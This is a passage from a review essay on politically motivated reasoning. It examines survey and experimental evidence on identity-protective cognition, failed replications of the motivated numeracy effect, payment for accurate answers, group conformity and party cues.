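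Pennycook and colleagues then tried to strengthen people's political motives directly. In two experiments, which analysed responses from 808 and 911 people, participants rated arguments for and against human-caused climate change. In the control groups, people who did better on the test of tempting wrong answers favoured arguments that suited their party more strongly. Asking people to view the arguments "through a political lens" weakened that link, clearly in the second experiment and less certainly in the first. The researchers had expected the theory to predict the opposite. They acknowledge that the instruction may have made some people notice their bias and suppress it, so the result doesn't rule out political motives that affect people without their noticing.

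They conclude that teaching basic science would help more than concentrating on political divisions. The survey alone can't establish that, because people who already trust scientists may both learn more science and accept more of what scientists conclude. If so, extra lessons would help less than the correlations suggest.

### Fear of disapproval and silence

People may also accept a fact but keep quiet about it. The best-known theory of political silence is the "spiral of silence", which the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, a study of 15 European countries, describes how it works. People become more willing to express their view when they sense growing support for it, and less willing when they sense a hostile climate. The view voiced more often then looks more popular than it is, which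 gives the other side another reason to stay quiet.

The fear behind the spiral of silence differs from fear of one's own party. A Republican who works in a mostly Democratic office may say nothing about guns there, although every other Republican he knows would agree with him. He fits the theory, but he isn't dissenting from his own group, so he has no reason to misread a study to protect his standing in it. A survey showing that many people hide unpopular opinions would therefore be weak evidence of how many fear their own side.

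The pilot survey by Spelman and colleagues asked about fear of one's own party. Expected reactions had a correlation of 0.22 with silence, so they accounted for only about 5% of the variation in it. With a correlation this weak, many people would expect hostility and speak anyway, or expect tolerance and still say nothing.

The spiral of silence theory also describes change over time, so a single survey is a poor test of it. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have tested how the process develops. He surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and estimated whether changes in the opinion climate went with changes in their willingness to speak. He reports that the findings support the theory's account of change. However, unemployment is not an obvious test of party loyalty, and people's willingness to say something is different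 from their willingness to believe it.

### Other explanations for the same answers

The claim that people read the same evidence differently is especially hard to test with these surveys, because respondents had not seen the same evidence. Dolan (2021) reports in *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* that the liberals in the Covid study tended to get their news from outlets such as the *New York Times* and the conservatives from outlets such as Fox News. People with greater verbal ability were the most likely to choose media that matched their politics. Two careful readers could come to disagree simply by believing what they read. Shoots-Reinhard told Dolan that interpretation mattered too, since conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that if cases were rare, they would stay rare. But that difference could also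 have arisen because they had read different things about how fast the virus spread.

People can choose a news source to protect an identity, out of habit, because it is what is on at home, or because they honestly judge it reliable. The 2012 climate survey similarly cannot show why people trust or distrust climate scientists, and Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that trust also affects how the public responds to climate science. A hierarchical individualist who distrusts climate scientists would give the same low rating whether that distrust came from experience or from a wish to agree with friends.

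Some survey answers may not reflect what people believe. Pennycook and colleagues cite research suggesting that survey differences between the parties often reflect a desire for conflict or the design of the questions, rather than different beliefs. Someone who rates the risk from climate change at zero may be expressing support for a side. Paying people for correct answers is one way to check, but it is hard to apply to a question about how serious a risk is. Respondents may also hide their views from the interviewer, so a survey about silence can miss some of the people who stay silent.

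When people do admit to holding back, their reason is often unclear. A person may avoid politics at dinner out of fear, tact or boredom, and a survey that asks only whether people keep their opinions to themselves cannot distinguish these motives. Asking how they expect others to react helps, but silence could be causing the fear. A Democrat who has never told her friends that she doubts gun bans has not seen how they would respond, so she has no chance to correct a wrong guess. If she wonders why she keeps quiet, she may also conclude that her friends must be intolerant.

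Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether fear or silence came first, but it can't rule out an outside event that affects both. After a mass shooting, the Democrat might expect her friends to be angrier than usual and also keep her doubts to herself out of respect for the victims. Her fear and silence would then increase together, even if neither caused the other.

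## Experiments that give opposing groups the same evidence

In an experiment, unlike a survey, researchers can show everybody the same evidence and change only which side it helps.

In a study published in 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described a scientist with the same credentials to all participants but varied the scientist's position on a disputed risk, such as climate change. The scientist had written a book, held a doctorate from one major university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Participants said whether they would tell a friend that this person seemed to be an expert. The researchers surveyed 1,500 American adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. People were much more likely to call the scientist an expert if the scientist's position matched their own cultural values,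 as UPI (2010) reported when the results came out.

If people judge experts this way, each side can sincerely believe that science supports it. Suppose ten equally qualified scientists have commented on a risk, and eight think it is serious. A reader who accepts both doubters as experts, but only two of the other eight, will count an even split. Kahan said in a statement that the problem was not that one side believes science and the other distrusts it.

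However, there is no correct answer to whether someone seems like an expert, so prior beliefs could explain the result without any wish to please a group. The result also may not extend to large numbers of experts, since a whole profession may be harder to dismiss than one author. If people routinely dismissed experts whose conclusions their group disliked, news of a scientific consensus should push the groups further apart. Van der Linden (2017) writes in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, a reply to Kahan's criticism of his research, that this prediction has largely failed.

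The table in the gun study allows a stricter test because it has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the reader already believes.

### How the table misleads

Here is one version of the table. Participants saw the four counts but not the last two columns, which contain the arithmetic they needed to do.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | All cities | Share where crime rose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
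| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Crime fell in 25.2% of the cities with a ban, against 16.4% of those without one. At first sight the table seems to show that bans go with more crime, because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without. But the table includes more than twice as many cities with a ban. Someone who compares the 223 cities with the 75 where there was a ban and crime fell will make the same mistake, because crime also rose in most cities without a ban.

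In the other version, Kahan and colleagues swapped the headings "rose" and "fell" but kept the numbers in place. The correct answer is then that bans go with more crime, but both shortcuts lead to the opposite answer. Yu and Opfer (2024) point out in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* that people who use a shortcut therefore do worse than if they had ignored the numbers and guessed.

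### The original result

In the original experiment, 59% of the 1,111 participants chose the wrong answer. Even when the table was about skin cream, only 48% of people who scored in the top half of a nine-question numeracy test read it correctly. Of those with seven or more answers right, roughly the top tenth, 75% did. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans with similar numeracy scores did about equally well on the skin-cream table.

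When the same numbers were about guns, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly, and politics now made a difference. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people with three right answers on the numeracy test and people with seven. This is how much more likely the higher scorers were to read the gun table correctly, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
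|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answer suited their side | 21 ± 16 | 32 ± 20 |
| Correct answer went against their side | 3 ± 16 | 11 ± 20 |

Numeracy helped people find the correct answer when they liked it, but helped little or not at all when they disliked it. Among people with low numeracy scores, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than were partisans on the other side. Among high scorers, the gap was 45 points. Researchers call this widening "motivated numeracy".

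Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to when people stop working on the problem. If a shortcut gives a welcome answer, even a good reasoner accepts it. If the answer is unwelcome, everyone has a reason to check it, but only numerate people are likely to do the calculation correctly. The researchers also considered whether participants were picking their side's answer without looking at the numbers. If so, people with low numeracy would have done as well as anyone when the correct answer suited them, but they did worse.

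The evidence that skill widens the gap was never very precise. The 45-point gap is 20 points larger than the 25-point gap, give or take 16, so the data fit an increase of anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Only about one participant in ten scored seven or more, so the estimate for high scorers relies heavily on a small group.

The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that participants were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that bans went with more crime, after allowing for politics and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, an ordinary expectation could affect how people read the table about as much as party loyalty did.

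### Attempts to repeat it

Most early attempts to replicate the finding succeeded. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists several. Kahan and Peters, who had both worked on the original study, found the same pattern in a sample of 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka extended it to health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage with 1,347 participants, and Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians who read about climate change. But *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reports only a general partisan bias, which did not increase with numerical skill.

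Connor and colleagues got the same mixed result. They recruited 746 people, mostly British, and used a table about whether stricter border checks reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Only 43% of participants answered correctly, which is clearly worse than guessing. People read the border table better when the answer suited their worldview, but numerate people were no more biased than others. (Connor and colleagues say that they reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect", by which they mean the bias itself.)

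Their experiment had a limited chance of detecting an effect of skill. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money. The average participant got 5.37 of the seven numeracy questions right, so the test could not separate good reasoners from very good ones. Participants also had to spend ten minutes researching the topic before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

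Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, reported in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. In a preregistered study, researchers record their predictions and planned analysis in advance, so they can't choose the most favorable analysis afterwards. According to Yu and Opfer, the study had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology.

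Lind and colleagues asked 1,015 people to read a table about the effects of taking in refugees. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69.3% of them found the correct answer when it agreed with their ideology, compared with 50.5% when it did not. This bias was large, but no larger among numerate people. Baker and colleagues reached the same conclusion after giving each participant tables on several issues, including guns, health insurance, welfare and climate change. More numerate people made fewer mistakes on every issue, but the difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers stayed about the same.

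Experiments with Covid-19 data also failed to find the extra bias among numerate people. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, lists six failed replications, two of which used Covid-19 data. It also lists three studies with mixed results and one independent success, the Australian one.

Kahan and Peters replied that the failures might come from small convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, and that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans. They had a point, because people who take online studies for money can be unusually good with numbers, which can leave researchers with too few low scorers to compare with the high scorers. Participants recruited by Yu and Opfer through an online job site averaged 4.72 on a nine-question test like the original one, compared with 3.7 in the original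 sample.

But the reply doesn't explain everything. A study with 3,000 participants is not small, and if the effect appears only in a large sample of typical Americans, it is odd that it appeared among 504 Australians.

### A test on a representative sample

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried to meet this objection by using AmeriSpeak, a panel whose organisers select members by chance (probability sampling) instead of waiting for volunteers. They first consulted one of the original researchers, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. They tested 2,355 people in January 2022, about twice as many as in the original experiment.

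Participants gave their position on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-question numeracy test and read a table with the same numbers as Kahan's. Both the topic and the answer the table supported were random. The evidence was concordant if its correct reading supported the position of the participant's own side, and discordant if it contradicted that position.

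People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the evidence was concordant. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the policy, the difference fell only slightly, to 8.1 points. Prior beliefs had a separate effect, making people about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer agreed with what they already thought.

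Numeracy helped people read both kinds of evidence by almost the same amount. The estimated benefit was 0.111 for concordant tables and 0.110 for discordant ones. The interaction, which measures how much numeracy changed the partisan gap, was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points per unit of numeracy. The result was similar for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

On gun control, the topic of the original study, the pattern was reversed. The partisan gap was 19.2 points among people with below-median numeracy and 1.9 points, not distinguishable from zero, among those above the median. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, since each topic had only about a fifth of the participants. Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that could also have been due to chance.

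This is strong evidence against motivated numeracy because the sample was the kind that the theory's defenders had asked for. It is also the best evidence that the basic partisan bias is real. Each person saw a randomly assigned table, so a difference in ability between the parties can't explain why people did better with concordant tables.

The 8.1 points are harder to interpret. Part of this remaining gap could come from prior beliefs that the survey question measured only roughly. Someone who says that gun bans probably work may be much more certain than the question lets them show, and that certainty can still affect their answer about the table. And since nobody read a neutral table, the experiment can't show whether partisanship helped people with welcome evidence, hindered them with unwelcome evidence, or did both.

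### Making the numbers easier

If people rely on what they already think because the arithmetic is tedious, the bias should shrink when the numbers are easier to read. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues in which this happened. Participants read a forecast that a law letting citizens carry concealed guns would reduce sexual assaults by somewhere between 500 and 9,000. When asked which values in that range were most likely, supporters of gun rights tended to favour the higher ones and other people the lower ones. A picture showing that the middle values were most likely reduced this difference substantially.

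Baker and colleagues had less success with the table task. They gave some participants much simpler tables, such as one with counts of 20 and 10 in the first row and 15 and 15 in the second. The correct comparison is 67% against 50%, and both usual shortcuts lead to the right answer. People made fewer mistakes, but they still did better when the answer suited their politics. So misleading shortcuts can't be the only cause of the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues object that participants still had to turn the counts into proportions, which may have been enough to discourage them.

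They tested this by asking participants to judge from a table whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell after towns in Germany made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. The participants were non-Muslims living in Britain, 974 in the first experiment and 1,004 in the second. They filled in a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which covers respect for authority, conservatism and traditional values. The main analysis compared people with especially high and especially low scores. The researchers expected high scorers to prefer the answer that support rose, and low scorers to prefer the answer that it fell.

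Everyone tried the problem twice. On the second attempt in the first experiment, a paragraph below the table explained the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages inside the table, next to the counts. The figures below show how much more often people were right when the answer suited their ideology, in percentage points. (For the second attempt with a written explanation, they follow from the averages over both attempts that Gustafsson and colleagues report.)

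| | Written explanation: first attempt | Written explanation: second attempt | Percentages in table: first attempt | Percentages in table: second attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High authoritarianism | 23 | 9 | 33 | 2 |
| Low authoritarianism | 18 | 14 | 19 | 13 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the written explanation reduced the bias only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, while the percentages reduced it substantially. The difference is surprising because the explanation also contained percentages. They suspect that many people didn't bother to read the explanation properly.

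Almost all the extra benefit went to the high-authoritarian group. At first, 64% of them were right when the table showed extremism rising and 31% when it showed extremism falling. With the percentages in view, 64% and 62% were right. In the low-authoritarian group, both kinds of help reduced the gap by only about 5 points.

On their first attempt, people in the high-authoritarian group read the skin-cream tables correctly about 40% of the time. They did about 24 points better than that on the prayer-room tables when the answer was welcome, and about 8 points worse when it was unwelcome. When the tables included percentages, they were right between 62% and 67% of the time on every version, political or not. This is what would happen if people relied on their expectations instead of doing the arithmetic, and put those expectations aside once they could see the answer. The low-authoritarian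 group fits this explanation less well. Ideology mostly hurt their accuracy when the answer was unwelcome, and a good part of the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers remained when the tables included percentages.

Each cell in these comparisons has only about 40 people, so the exact figures could easily change in another sample. No group tried the problem twice without help, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Some people may also have kept a wrong answer only to be consistent.

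Yu and Opfer showed 1,000 American adults either the usual table or two horizontal lines of equal length, one for each row of the table. The green part of each line stood for decreases and the red part for increases, so people could compare the proportions by eye. With the lines, 56% answered correctly, compared with 43% with the table. People who saw the lines first also did slightly better when they later used the table.

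But the lines did not improve accuracy more on the gun problem than on the skin cream problem. Yu and Opfer had predicted that they would, because they expected clearer data to reduce partisan bias as well as ordinary mistakes. Better graphics can therefore make people more accurate without bringing the two sides closer together. There was some partisan bias to reduce, since conservatives were less accurate than liberals when the table showed that gun bans were associated with less crime.

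### Whether the bias is motivated

In the original experiment, numerate people might still have behaved as Kahan described. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that this would not count as motivated reasoning in Kahan's own sense, because his explanation of the table task does not involve anyone changing how much weight they give to the evidence.

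Suppose a numerate Democrat sees the version of the gun table shown above. She notices the 223 and thinks that bans have failed. She dislikes this answer, so she does the calculation and correctly finds that the table favours bans. If she sees the other version, the 223 suggests that bans work, so she stops there, satisfied. She gets the answer wrong, but she hasn't discounted any evidence, because she never found out what it showed. Her politics affected whether she did the calculation, but not how she did it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason, as distinct from motivated reasoning.

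Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people do the calculation for skin cream, when no answer threatens them, so the lack of a threat can't explain why these people would stop early when a gun table seems to support their side. They may stop because they fear what they might find, but then they are choosing not to look, much as someone might avoid a newspaper that often carries bad news about their party. The philosopher Neil Levy has suggested that capable people recognise the threat and then stop reasoning carefully. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that people could recognise the threat only by doing the calculation first.

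They are right about the mechanism, but the mechanism matters less for the result. The imaginary Democrat concludes that bans work whichever version she sees, so the evidence doesn't affect her answer. She is as closed to unwelcome studies as someone who gives them no weight. Kunda's broader idea of motivated reasoning also includes biased searching, and checking only the answers one dislikes is a clear example.

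The mechanism matters for remedies. If people stop reasoning too early, showing them the answer should help, as it did for the high-authoritarian group in the prayer-room study. If they understand the evidence and reject it anyway, clearer numbers won't make much difference. The bias that Baker and colleagues found with easy tables is harder to explain by early stopping, because even a quick look at those tables usually gave the right answer.

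People may instead have had no motive to protect anything and simply been influenced by what they expected to see. Some of the best evidence comes from the skin-cream tables. Before showing the data, Yu and Opfer asked participants whether they thought a new cream would make rashes better or worse. In an analysis they had not planned, numeracy helped more when the table agreed with a person's expectation. This was true for guns and also for an imaginary skin cream, over which nobody risks losing friends. Their planned test, which used party and ideology instead of expectations, found no such effect.

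In the first experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, high-authoritarian participants read the skin-cream table correctly 68% of the time when it showed rashes improving and 36% of the time when it showed them getting worse. The researchers suggest this happened because people expect a skin cream to work. The difference was larger than the same group's bias about prayer rooms, but it did not appear in the second experiment.

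Yu and Opfer's results call for some caution, because they registered their plan only after analysing data from the first 429 participants. Also, on two of the four tables, more numerate people did worse than less numerate people, which neither expectations nor party loyalty easily explains. But their data do show why party is a poor stand-in for belief. Political orientation correlated at only 0.24 with participants' views on whether gun control increases crime, so a researcher who knows only someone's party will often be wrong about which answer that person expects.

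Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate motives from prior beliefs. They add that the answers were irrational either way, because the task was to say what the table showed. But an irrational mistake isn't necessarily motivated. A hurried participant with no wish to defend a party may misread the instructions and answer "Do gun bans work?" instead of "What does this table show?"

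### Identity and skill

The identity effect is well supported. Researchers have found it in the United States and Europe, on guns, immigration, refugees, prayer rooms and several other issues. The most reliable estimate of its size is about 9 percentage points. If 100 people read a table that suits their side and another 100 read one that doesn't, about nine more in the first group will get it right. The original experiment found much larger gaps, of 25 to 45 points, but those were for fairly strong partisans and a single issue. The effect also varies with how the data are presented, and in one group, showing percentages almost removed it.

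The claim that skill amplifies the effect is now hard to defend. The original estimate was imprecise, and neither most independent replications nor the large study on a representative sample found the amplification. It may still occur for some unusual topics or populations. But numeracy generally helps people interpret both welcome and unwelcome evidence, so teaching people to compare proportions should make them more accurate without making them more partisan.

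Neither finding shows that people feared what their friends would think, because the researchers didn't vary or measure how much rejection participants expected for giving the other side's answer.

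## Experiments that change the stakes of an answer

To test whether an expected social cost distorts people's reasoning, researchers have to change that cost and see whether the reasoning changes. They have tried surrounding people with a group that disagrees with them, paying for correct answers, and telling people where their party stands, but each method also changes something besides the social cost.

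### Group pressure in a discussion

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch placed each participant in a group whose other members secretly worked for Asch, and asked everyone to compare the lengths of lines. When the others agreed on a wrong answer, many participants gave the same answer without believing it. Psychologists call this compliance. They distinguish it from private acceptance, in which someone comes to think the group is right, and only the latter could involve distorted reasoning.

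Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate these two effects on a question people cared about. In November 2011, Pennsylvania State University's board fired Joe Paterno, its longtime football coach, after police charged one of his former assistants with sexually abusing children. Paterno was a symbol of the university, and students protested in the streets. Two years later, the study's participants still opposed the firing by almost two to one.

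The study had 58 participants, nearly all of them students there. Each discussion group had one real participant and two to four people who worked for the researchers and posed as students. Everyone read extracts from an investigator's report on the scandal. The participant then said whether the board should have fired Paterno, and the others took the opposite side. After at least half an hour of argument, the participant filled in an anonymous ballot. A control group read the same extracts and a written summary of the arguments, then answered alone.

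In the discussion groups, 38% of participants (13 of 34) had changed their answer by the final ballot, compared with 8% of the control group (2 of 24). Raters also watched videos of the discussions and judged whether each participant had changed position aloud:

| | Changed on the secret ballot | Did not change on the ballot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changed aloud | 33% | 10% |
| Did not change aloud | 10% | 47% |

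(The left-hand column adds up to 43%, not 38%. Thirteen people are 43% of 30, so the breakdown may leave out four participants.)

About three quarters of those who gave way aloud also did so on the ballot, when they no longer had to please anyone, so most of them were not just being polite. But the ballot came straight after the discussion, and Mallinson and Hatemi report no later follow-up, so the new opinions may not have lasted. One man who changed only on the ballot told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it openly. He was bothered by being seen to back down, which is a different social cost from being seen to dissent.

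Mallinson and Hatemi conclude that information matters but that hearing it from other people matters more. Nearly half of the participants in the discussions volunteered afterwards that they had felt pressured or intimidated. But people in a discussion can also answer objections, which a printed summary can't do. And if several fellow students who have read the same report all disagree with you, that is some reason to think you have missed something.

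The sample was also small. Sixteen of the 34 people in the discussion groups came from a pilot without random assignment. Without them, the difference between the groups is about the same size but could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Most participants also began on the side that was popular on campus, so the strangers in the room were pressuring them to move away from the campus majority. The study shows people yielding to whoever was in front of them, which is different from defending the position of a group they have to live with.

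### Paying for correct answers

A voter normally gains nothing by being right about unemployment, but a payment for correct answers changes that. If partisans disagree about facts because loyalty matters slightly more to them than accuracy, even a dollar might be enough to change their answers.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this with national samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They asked for facts such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage looking up answers. Some participants could earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer, and others were offered nothing. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that flattered the participant's party and 28.1% were wrong in the direction that embarrassed it. The researchers used the difference, 11.5 percentage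 points, as their measure of bias. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points.

A 2008 experiment also tested an alternative to payment, an on-screen message asking people to answer as accurately as they could because it was important to the research. Bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4 with the message and to 3.8 with payment. These estimates are rough, with a margin of error of about 7 points on each reduction. But if a request works about as well as money, many people may not have been treating the questions as a test of fact.

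Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. If a question has three possible answers, and a correct one earns $1 while "don't know" earns 40 cents, a Democrat who has no idea what happened to unemployment under a Republican president can expect about 33 cents from a guess, so she does better to say "don't know". In an ordinary survey she loses nothing by guessing that unemployment rose, and her guess looks like a partisan belief. In two experiments, small payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers, and people often recognised that they didn't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

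Payment also makes people's judgments of news less partisan. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, the first of them in late 2020, participants judged 16 headlines, including four true and four false ones that suited each party. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for telling true from false. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other side. In the first experiment, they accepted 52% of these with payment and 38% without. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines.

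Judging a headline takes no arithmetic, but the table task in the gun study does. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, gave 3,050 Americans a similar table showing whether Covid cases rose or fell in cities that required masks. Two thirds of them learned before seeing the table that a correct answer would earn them $1. The offer made no difference to how many people answered correctly. People may try harder or answer more candidly when they are paid, but payment doesn't give them the skill to compare ratios.

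These are the partisan gaps in the studies that measured them on a comparable basis, with and without payment:

| Study | What the gap measures | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | Errors that flatter one's party minus errors that embarrass it, in points | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| First headline experiment | Headlines believed from one's own side minus those from the other | 1.91 | 1.31 |
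| Second headline experiment | The same | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| Chung and colleagues, more numerate people | Accuracy on welcome tables minus accuracy on unwelcome ones, in points | 15 | 9 |
| Chung and colleagues, less numerate people | The same | 4 | −1 |

The gap shrank every time, but the reductions in the mask study could be due to chance. Chung and colleagues treat this as finding no effect, though their data do not rule one out. They estimate that payment removed about three quarters of the bias for someone of average numeracy, with a margin of error that runs from removing all of it to slightly increasing it.

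Other results from the mask study are harder to explain. In an unplanned analysis, payment reduced the bias among conservatives by 24 to 30 points but increased it by 15 points among the more numerate liberals. The bias appeared only when people took the numeracy test after reading the table. Perhaps doing arithmetic problems first made people more inclined to calculate, in which case the test reduced the bias more than the dollar payment did.

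### Insincere answers or careless ones

Suppose a Democrat in 2008 overstates the unemployment rate in an ordinary survey but gets it right when a correct answer earns $2. She may have known the right figure all along and given a higher one to make a point about President Bush. This is called expressive responding, and payment discourages it because a wrong answer loses her the $2. Or she may not have had a figure in mind and assumed that things must be bad under a Republican, until the money gave her a reason to search her memory further. Both explanations predict the same drop in the partisan gap.

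Insincerity and carelessness have different implications for the claim that social costs bend reasoning. If a partisan answered insincerely, her reasoning was fine and reassurance has nothing to correct. If she answered carelessly, her party did affect her conclusion, but so weakly that a small reward could undo the effect.

Prior and colleagues found that payment and the appeal for accuracy made no difference among people who knew little about politics. Without these interventions, the most knowledgeable people were the most biased, but with them, they were no more biased than anyone else. This fits the idea that some people were withholding the right answer, since only people who know an answer can withhold it. But knowledgeable people also have more to recall when they search their memories. Later researchers attribute most of the gap to people who don't know the answer and guess in their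 party's favor, and less of it to people who know the answer but deliberately give one that favors their party.

In the headline experiments, people spent slightly longer on each headline when they could earn money, which suggests some extra effort. Few participants reported responding to the payment by guessing what fact-checkers would say, which would only have replaced one kind of insincerity with another. In the fourth experiment, a message about the value of accuracy, without payment, raised belief in the other side's true headlines from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for payment, but it did not clearly reduce the overall partisan gap.

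The timing of the offer can also help separate the explanations. Chung and colleagues announced the payment before people saw the table, so it could affect how carefully they read it. They contrast this with a 2018 experiment by Khanna and Sood, who announced the payment after people had seen the numbers. At that point, it should mainly affect which answer people reported. In that experiment, payment reduced bias among opponents of carrying concealed guns but not among supporters. So at least some opponents had probably understood an unwelcome table and were reluctant to say so, unless the offer led them to check the numbers again.

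Whichever explanation is right, payment raises the reward for accuracy without changing the social consequences of an answer. The participants answered online surveys, with no friends or fellow party members looking on. People can give answers that favor their party without fearing anyone, so a gap that shrinks with payment is not evidence that they were afraid. The gap that remains could still include insincere answers, since a dollar is very little compared with a friendship, if people feel that a friendship is at stake. It could also exist simply because people learned different things from different news sources.

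### A reward for pleasing one's own side

The second headline experiment came closer to testing the social motive. One group of its 998 participants could earn up to a dollar by predicting which headlines their own party would like if the participants posted them on social media. They made each prediction just before judging whether the headline was accurate. Another group could earn both this reward and the one for accuracy.

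| Reward offered | True headlines believed minus false ones believed | Headlines believed from one's own side minus the other |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| For accuracy | 3.01 | 1.26 |
| For predicting the party's approval | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| For both | 2.42 | not reported |

Across the experiment, thinking about what allies would like made people somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although the group rewarded only for doing this did not differ clearly from the group given no reward. The researchers conclude that social goals interfere with accuracy. But the partisan gap hardly moved, from 1.72 to 1.76, and it should have grown if a wish for approval had pulled people's judgments towards their party. Answering an extra question before each judgment could have made people less accurate through distraction alone.

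The social reward did affect sharing. Participants who had been thinking about their party's approval were more inclined to share headlines that suited their own side, whether true or false. This would be expected if approval affects what people say more easily than what they believe. The test was mild, though, because participants earned money for predicting approval and did not stand to gain or lose approval themselves.

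### Following the party's lead

Researchers can also keep a policy the same and change which party is said to support it, information that political scientists call a party cue. The best-known demonstration is *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), which reports four studies in which students read news articles about welfare policies. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on their party's position, and little on the policy's content or their own ideology, even when they thought hard about the policy.

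In the fourth study, Cohen found that the party's position changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought it expressed. So the students saw the policy itself differently, rather than just voting with their side. They also denied that their party's position had influenced them, although they thought party positions influenced other people, especially their opponents. If party loyalty works this way, people can't correct for it by examining their own reasoning.

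The effect on assumptions resembles identity-protective cognition, but ordinary learning would also produce it, without any social threat. Suppose a voter's party supports 80% of the welfare policies she would favour if she studied them, and 20% of those she would oppose. The party's support is then evidence that she would favour a policy, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If she starts undecided about a policy and learns that her party supports it, she should become 80% confident that she would favour it. She should also fill in missing details to match, for instance by assuming that her party's welfare plan treats poor families decently.

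If people use party cues as a substitute for information, the cues should matter less once people know more about the policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested this in two large experiments. Giving people information about the policy weakened the party's influence, but making them think harder did not. That counts somewhat against the hope that partisans could escape their party's influence through effort alone, since thinking harder helps little without more information to think about. The result fits the learning explanation better than the social one, because a loyal member risks her standing by disagreeing however much she knows. But detailed information can also make the party's position harder to justify to oneself, and Kunda's work suggests that people need a justification.

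People also care why their party holds a position. In another series of experiments, researchers suggested to some participants that special interests had shaped their party's stance, and on average those participants followed it less. Someone who wants good advice should discount it when the adviser may be serving special interests, but someone who only wants to agree with other party members has less reason to do so, unless the suggestion makes the party's position look like a betrayal of what those members believe.

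Opponents' views can also be informative. Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Fowler and Howell and, like them, found that partisans changed their policy preferences in response to leaders of both parties. A wish to please one's own side doesn't easily explain this, except when people move away from what the other side supports.

Cohen's studies had between 28 and 79 students each, and later results are less dramatic. In a survey experiment with 4,019 adults about military intervention in South Korea, telling people that both parties supported it, rather than that both opposed it, raised support by 12 to 22 percentage points. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties also moved support, by 5 to 12 points. Because the two parties agreed in both versions, supporting or opposing intervention didn't identify anyone as a Democrat or a Republican.

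*Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* reports that estimates of party cue influence vary too much to generalise about their size. It also points out that most single surveys leave open whether the effect lasts. If a large effect has mostly gone ten minutes after the survey, parties have less power over opinion than it seemed. Liberals and conservatives do not appear to differ much in their responses, according to four preregistered experiments in *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*.

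### Expecting to explain oneself

If fear of disapproval makes people follow their party, they should follow it more closely when they expect an audience. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant experiment that Bolsen and colleagues published in 2014. Participants read about an American energy law passed in 2007 and said how much they supported it. The researchers told some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law.

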